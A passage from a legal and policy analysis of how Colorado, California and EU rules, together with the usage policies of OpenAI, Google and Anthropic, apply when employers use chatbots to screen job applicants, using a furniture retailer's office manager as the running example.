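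Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) quotes the order, which covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction that xAI had yet to request. The law firm calculated that xAI had to file by June 11. No public report appears to confirm that it did, and it is unclear how the order ends if xAI never files. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) still described enforcement as suspended in October.

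If the order is still in force in January, the attorney general could not act on violations that happen while it applies, even after the order ends. The first applicants entitled to a notice might therefore never have that right enforced, though they could still sue the retailer for discrimination.

xAI has less to attack than it did. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* suggests that the new law may make some or all of the claims moot, because legislators removed many of the provisions at issue. A duty to send factual notices is probably easier to defend than a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

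### California's test of human involvement

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which are separate from the state's employment rules, also take effect on January 1, 2027. They apply only if the technology substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids them if the person making the decision knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the result.

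Zweifel-Keegan notes that they also exempt many smaller businesses. A company is covered only if it has revenue above roughly $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The furniture retailer probably meets none of these tests, so the table's last column is based on a larger chain.

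| What the manager does | Colorado | California, for a large chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejects everyone below six unread | Covered | Covered |
| Glances at each file and nearly always follows the score | Presumed covered | Probably covered, because glancing isn't analysis |
| Studies each file and ends up agreeing with the score | Presumed covered, but the employer can rebut it | Not covered, if she understands the score |

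When California's rules apply, they give applicants more than Colorado's do. The business must explain in advance how the technology works, and must either let people opt out or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. An employer need not offer either if it uses the technology solely to assess someone's ability to do the job, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer relying on this exception would need evidence about accuracy and bias, which Colorado doesn't require.

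The condition in the table's last cell could apply to more chatbot users than their employers expect. A manager can study every file and have full authority to overrule the chatbot, but if she doesn't know what standard produced a score of six, she probably doesn't know how to interpret it. The chain might then have to treat the chatbot as having replaced her.

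## What model providers' usage policies forbid, and whether that shifts responsibility

Colorado's exemption for chatbots and the European Commission's draft guidelines both depend partly on the provider's usage policy, the rules a customer accepts when signing up. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not ban outright the use of their chatbots to choose among applicants. OpenAI and Google ban it when nobody reviews the result, while Anthropic, which makes Claude, allows customers to rank applicants under conditions such as telling the applicants.

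### The current policies

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid customers to automate "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas include employment, housing and credit. The previous version, *Usage policies* (2025), covered only high-stakes "decisions". The new one adds submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's important interests. Under the old wording, the furniture retailer's office manager could have argued that the only decision was her choice of two warehouse workers, and that the chatbot had merely narrowed the field. The new wording clearly covers rejecting 140 people unread, because that step affects them.

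Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on December 17, 2024, bans automated decisions that materially harm people's rights "without human supervision" in fields such as employment, finance and housing. "Supervision" is looser than "review", because someone can supervise a process without looking at each result. For ChatGPT's agent, OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* uses the even looser "human involvement", which might include a manager who only presses send. Neither company's main policy defines its term.

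Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on November 12, lists screening and ranking job candidates, ranking rental applications and assessing creditworthiness as high-risk uses. It allows them on two conditions. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone acts on it. The customer must also tell the applicant that AI produced the recommendation, though it needn't name Claude. "Qualified" means having the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field. The office manager may qualify for warehouse hiring but is less likely to qualify for store credit.

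| What the office manager does | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pulls licences and start dates from résumés | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, without conditions |
| Asks which of two applicants is stronger, then reads both files and decides | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if she tells them about the AI |
| Glances at each file and nearly always follows the score | Unclear | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
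| Rejects everyone below six unread | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Anthropic sets no conditions on Claude in the first row because it exempts internal summaries and analysis, and the application of fixed rules that leave the model no judgement. The exemption for analysis covers only work that is not the "ultimate" recommendation. A manager probably could not avoid the conditions by arguing that her scores were internal analysis and that the rejection was her own, because the policy expressly names screening and ranking, and her argument would leave most of it without effect.

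OpenAI also bans customers from using its services to evaluate people on their social behaviour or personal traits, with or without human review. Taken literally, this would forbid scoring a warehouse applicant's reliability even if the manager read every file. OpenAI probably means something narrower, such as social scoring, since a literal reading would leave little for its rule on employment to permit.

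OpenAI has applied one set of rules to all its products since October 2025, although it can approve exceptions for particular partners. Google's policy covers every product that refers to it, and Anthropic's covers anyone who submits text to Claude, including through another company's software. Anthropic's *Usage Policy update* (2025) states that its high-risk requirements applied only to outputs that reached consumers, not to dealings between businesses. A manager who scored applicants privately could therefore have argued that the requirements did not apply to her. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents the latest changes to these requirements as clarifications, but for employers they look like an extension.

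Anthropic's policy requires employers to disclose their use of AI to applicants, which US federal law generally doesn't. But only Anthropic can enforce the policy. Applicants have no contract with Anthropic, and if an employer doesn't tell them it used AI, they have no reason to complain to Anthropic.

Some earlier policies were worded more strictly. An early version of Anthropic's policy barred automated decisions about employability and leases. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* once prohibited automated decisions on jobs, housing and finance, and did not mention supervision. When Google reworded the policy, it stated in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it was introducing no new policies and would enforce the existing ones as before. If so, "automated" already meant that no person was involved, and Google had never objected to supervised decisions.

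Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which governs medical models that developers can download and run themselves, still uses the old wording. That wording appears to ban all automated decisions about jobs, homes and money, but Google's explanation of the new wording suggests that the old one may allow supervised decisions. The ban is also in a list of examples of misleading content, so a developer could argue that it covers only decisions meant to deceive. A furniture shop is unlikely to use a medical model, but the same ambiguities in a similar licence would make it hard for a company to prove that it had excluded hiring.

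### Whether the policies satisfy Colorado

Colorado's law exempts a chatbot only if its usage policy prohibits using its output in consequential decisions. Anthropic's policy does not prohibit this. OpenAI and Google forbid some of these uses, but they let a manager have the chatbot rank applicants and then review the ranking, which is one of the main uses the law regulates.

ZwillGen expects the exemption to put most general-purpose chatbots outside the law, if providers meet its conditions. On the current wordings, that prediction looks wrong for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. OpenAI's best counterargument is its ban on judging personal traits, but even a literal reading of that ban would still let a manager rank applicants by experience.

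Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) makes the safer claim that common uses of ChatGPT and Claude are excluded if nobody specifically uses them for decisions in the listed fields. This is right, mainly because a chatbot that nobody uses for a consequential decision isn't covered technology. Ordinary users would therefore be unaffected if the exemption failed.

With these three chatbots, it no longer helps the retailer to argue that only the provider's intentions count, not the manager's, because the exemption also requires a policy prohibiting the use and there isn't one. If the manager's scores materially influence who gets an interview after January 1, 2027, the retailer owes the applicants a notice, and owes those it rejects an explanation and an opportunity for review.

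A provider that loses the exemption doesn't automatically have to hand over documents about its model. That duty depends on whether someone marketed, contracted, licensed or otherwise supplied the technology for such decisions. A retailer's lawyer could argue that Anthropic licensed candidate ranking when it listed the use and attached conditions. Anthropic could reply that allowing a use isn't the same as selling a product for it. That reply seems right for an ordinary subscription, though OpenAI could make it more easily because it never mentions ranking candidates.

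The policy could also affect who is liable for discrimination. In Colorado, a provider shares liability only to the extent that the customer used the technology as the provider intended, documented or contracted for. Anthropic could argue in court that a retailer broke its policy by rejecting applicants without anyone reading their files, but a retailer whose manager read every file and told every applicant about the AI stayed within the policy. A rejected applicant might therefore have a better claim against the provider when the retailer followed the policy.

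### Whether they satisfy the European Commission

The Commission's draft requires a provider to exclude high-risk uses clearly and keep its marketing consistent with that. A ban on unreviewed decisions isn't enough, because human review doesn't stop a system from being high-risk. If the draft becomes final and the policies stay as they are, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude will probably count as high-risk for hiring and credit when the rules start to apply in December 2027.

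Lawyers disagreed about this before the Commission's draft came out. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, Dessislava Savova of Clifford Chance suggested that a provider could distinguish between designing a system for a use and merely not preventing it, unless its own documents referred directly to high-risk uses. Anthropic's documents refer to such uses in detail. OpenAI's and Google's also refer to them, but only to restrict them, which is hardly promoting them. The Commission's draft leaves less room for Savova's distinction than she did.

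Providers could avoid the problem by banning these uses, but customers may not like it. Savova said the most advanced buyers already look at usage policies when they negotiate, and Victoria Hordern of Taylor Wessing could imagine providers competing on what they allow. If OpenAI banned CV screening for everyone except a few valuable clients, the article suggests treating those clients' version as a separate system, since it would have a different purpose. OpenAI's current policy would fit that approach, because an approved exception covers only the named partner and use.

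### What the companies advertise

OpenAI and Google are more cautious in their sample prompts than their policies require. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for HR* (2025), updated in May 2026, offers prompts for job descriptions, interview questions and summaries of exit surveys. The closest it comes to selecting candidates is a request to compare four "candidate screening or sourcing tools", which would direct the employer to another company's product. Google's *Prompts for Work* (2026) also keeps to job descriptions and interview questions. Google's *Prompts for HR* includes a request for 20 questions to "screen candidates", but these are for the manager to ask, and a later example starts after the team has chosen whom to hire.

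The Commission's draft exempts writing up qualifications that a person has chosen, but not working out what they should be. One of OpenAI's templates could do either, depending on how much the manager fills in. She describes the responsibilities, skills and team, and ChatGPT writes a job description that includes the required qualifications. In Google's version, the manager supplies the years of experience and key skills herself.

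Anthropic goes further on its *Human Resources* page, which promotes a Claude add-on for recruiting, performance reviews and analysing pay, though none of the examples ranks candidates. Its *Metaview* page lists a recruiting product that customers can connect to Claude, and promises "faster, better hiring decisions". Metaview presumably wrote that line, but it appears on Anthropic's site next to a button for adding the product to Claude. To exclude hiring, Anthropic would have to change these pages as well as its policy.

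In credit, the mortgage company Better has an app inside ChatGPT. The app relies on Better's own underwriting engine, so it is weaker evidence of ChatGPT's purpose. A regulator might still ask why ChatGPT offered the app if the chatbot supposedly excluded lending.

Other organizations are less careful about selection. *Screening resumes with ChatGPT*, a guide from the recruiting-software company Workable, gives prompts for ranking résumés and suggests uploading them five at a time if there are more than a handful. SHRM, the HR association, offered a webinar in August 2026 on using Claude for hiring decisions. A provider would find it hard to call candidate screening an unforeseeable use, even though neither the guide nor the webinar is the provider's own marketing.

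### What a model does when asked for a ranking

Vohra and Ravikiran's audit gives some evidence that current models don't routinely refuse requests to assess applicants, since it obtained ratings, shortlists and rankings from them. But it measured bias, not refusals, and its short prompts differ from an office manager's conversation in ChatGPT.

Fulfilling a request to rank applicants is consistent with the policies, since all three companies allow ranking if a person reviews it. This condition means that the model can't detect most violations from the request, because a manager who will read all 180 applications may type the same words as one who will read none. The model can recognise the forbidden use only if the user reveals it, for instance by asking for 140 rejection emails straight after the scores.

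When the model can't tell, it could give the ranking with a reminder that someone must read the applications. The reminder might not change much, because people in the hiring experiment followed biased recommendations even when they thought them poor. It could still matter in court, as Thomson Reuters' repeated warnings to users did in *Kidd*. Repeated warnings are much stronger evidence of what a provider intended than a clause customers accept once and never read.

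The provider would need to show a different message when a manager asks for a web search about an applicant. OpenAI forbids customers to aggregate or profile people's private or sensitive information without those people's authorisation. If ChatGPT showed that rule whenever a manager asked for a background profile, OpenAI could more easily deny that it meant to furnish consumer reports.

### What a provider can find out

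All three companies say they look for violations. OpenAI monitors use "with privacy safeguards", and Google combines automated systems with human review. Anthropic may warn customers, slow their access or close their accounts. OpenAI's policy contains no figures on how often the company has acted against employers, landlords or lenders, so an applicant can't learn from it whether the rule has ever protected anyone.

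Providers can recognise some patterns of use when they look for them. Anthropic reports that it found government propaganda offices, state media and commercial firms using Claude to run networks of fake accounts. Applicant screening is probably easier to spot, because users have little reason to disguise résumés. But unlike propaganda networks, which are always forbidden, even with human supervision, screening is forbidden only if nobody reviews the results.

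OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it replaced registration with monitoring. Through registration, OpenAI would learn that a start-up was building a recruiting tool without reading any prompts, but it wouldn't learn about the furniture retailer, which isn't building an application.

Colorado's law already makes some duties depend on what a provider knows, so a model maker may be safer if it never asks what its customers are building. The law's documentation rules extend to a developer that "becomes aware" of customers using its technology for consequential decisions, but only if the use is consistent with the intended and contracted uses. A provider that forbids a use and then sees it happening therefore has no duty under this provision. A company also isn't a developer if its model became a component of a decision tool without the company's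 "actual knowledge". Legislators could remove the incentive not to ask by also counting what a provider should have known.

### Whether knowledge should create a duty

The case for such a duty is that the provider could detect a bias across many small retailers that none of them could detect alone. It can also warn customers, test the model on similar requests and change the model if it fails those tests.

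False alarms would be a serious problem if the duty were to stop individual customers. Suppose a provider has a million business accounts, and 10,000 of them reject applicants without anyone reading their files. A detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 2% of the others would flag 9,000 accounts correctly and 19,800 wrongly. More than two-thirds of the flagged customers would have done nothing forbidden. Even 2% may be optimistic, because it can't detect whether the manager opened the files. Suspending accounts on this evidence would be unreasonable, but showing each customer a reminder would do little harm.

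Checking the flagged accounts by hand would reduce the errors, but the provider's staff would read the work histories, and perhaps the medical details, of applicants who have never dealt with the company. In the EU, examining the files for its own purposes could also make the provider a data controller. The provider could instead run an automatic check that shows a reminder and keeps no record. This would protect the applicants' privacy, but the provider would lack the knowledge that was supposed to create the duty.

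If a chatbot refused all ranking requests, it wouldn't have to guess who reads the files, but it isn't clear that applicants would benefit. The experiments with fictitious applicants showed that human employers discriminate too, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no racial gap in newer models, at least with short prompts. A refusal would help if it made the manager read all 180 applications carefully, but she might just skim the first 40. Refusing would also block useful tests, because a retailer that swaps the names on its applications to look for bias, or changes one fact to find the reason for a low score, sends the same kind of request as one screening applicants.

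A retailer that dislikes the warnings could download a model and run it on its own computer, where no provider can see the prompts and a licence is very hard to enforce. This limits monitoring, but a firm of 60 with no technical staff would more likely switch to another company's chatbot. That is a reason to give all chatbot providers the same duty rather than none. A large employer could run its own model more easily, but it is also easier for a regulator to find. A downloaded model can also help a rejected applicant, because her expert can test it years later if the employer keeps the same version and settings, whereas a provider may have withdrawn the model behind its chatbot.

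A provider can learn how customers use its chatbot without reading their chats. OpenAI can learn from the Resume Builder survey that managers take personnel questions to ChatGPT, and Anthropic lists candidate ranking in its own policy, so it has reason to expect that customers do it. A duty to test for bias in uses that a provider knows are common would require no monitoring and create no false alarms about individual customers. But it wouldn't alert anyone to the retailer's unread applications or let the woman with the career gap know that a chatbot had scored her.
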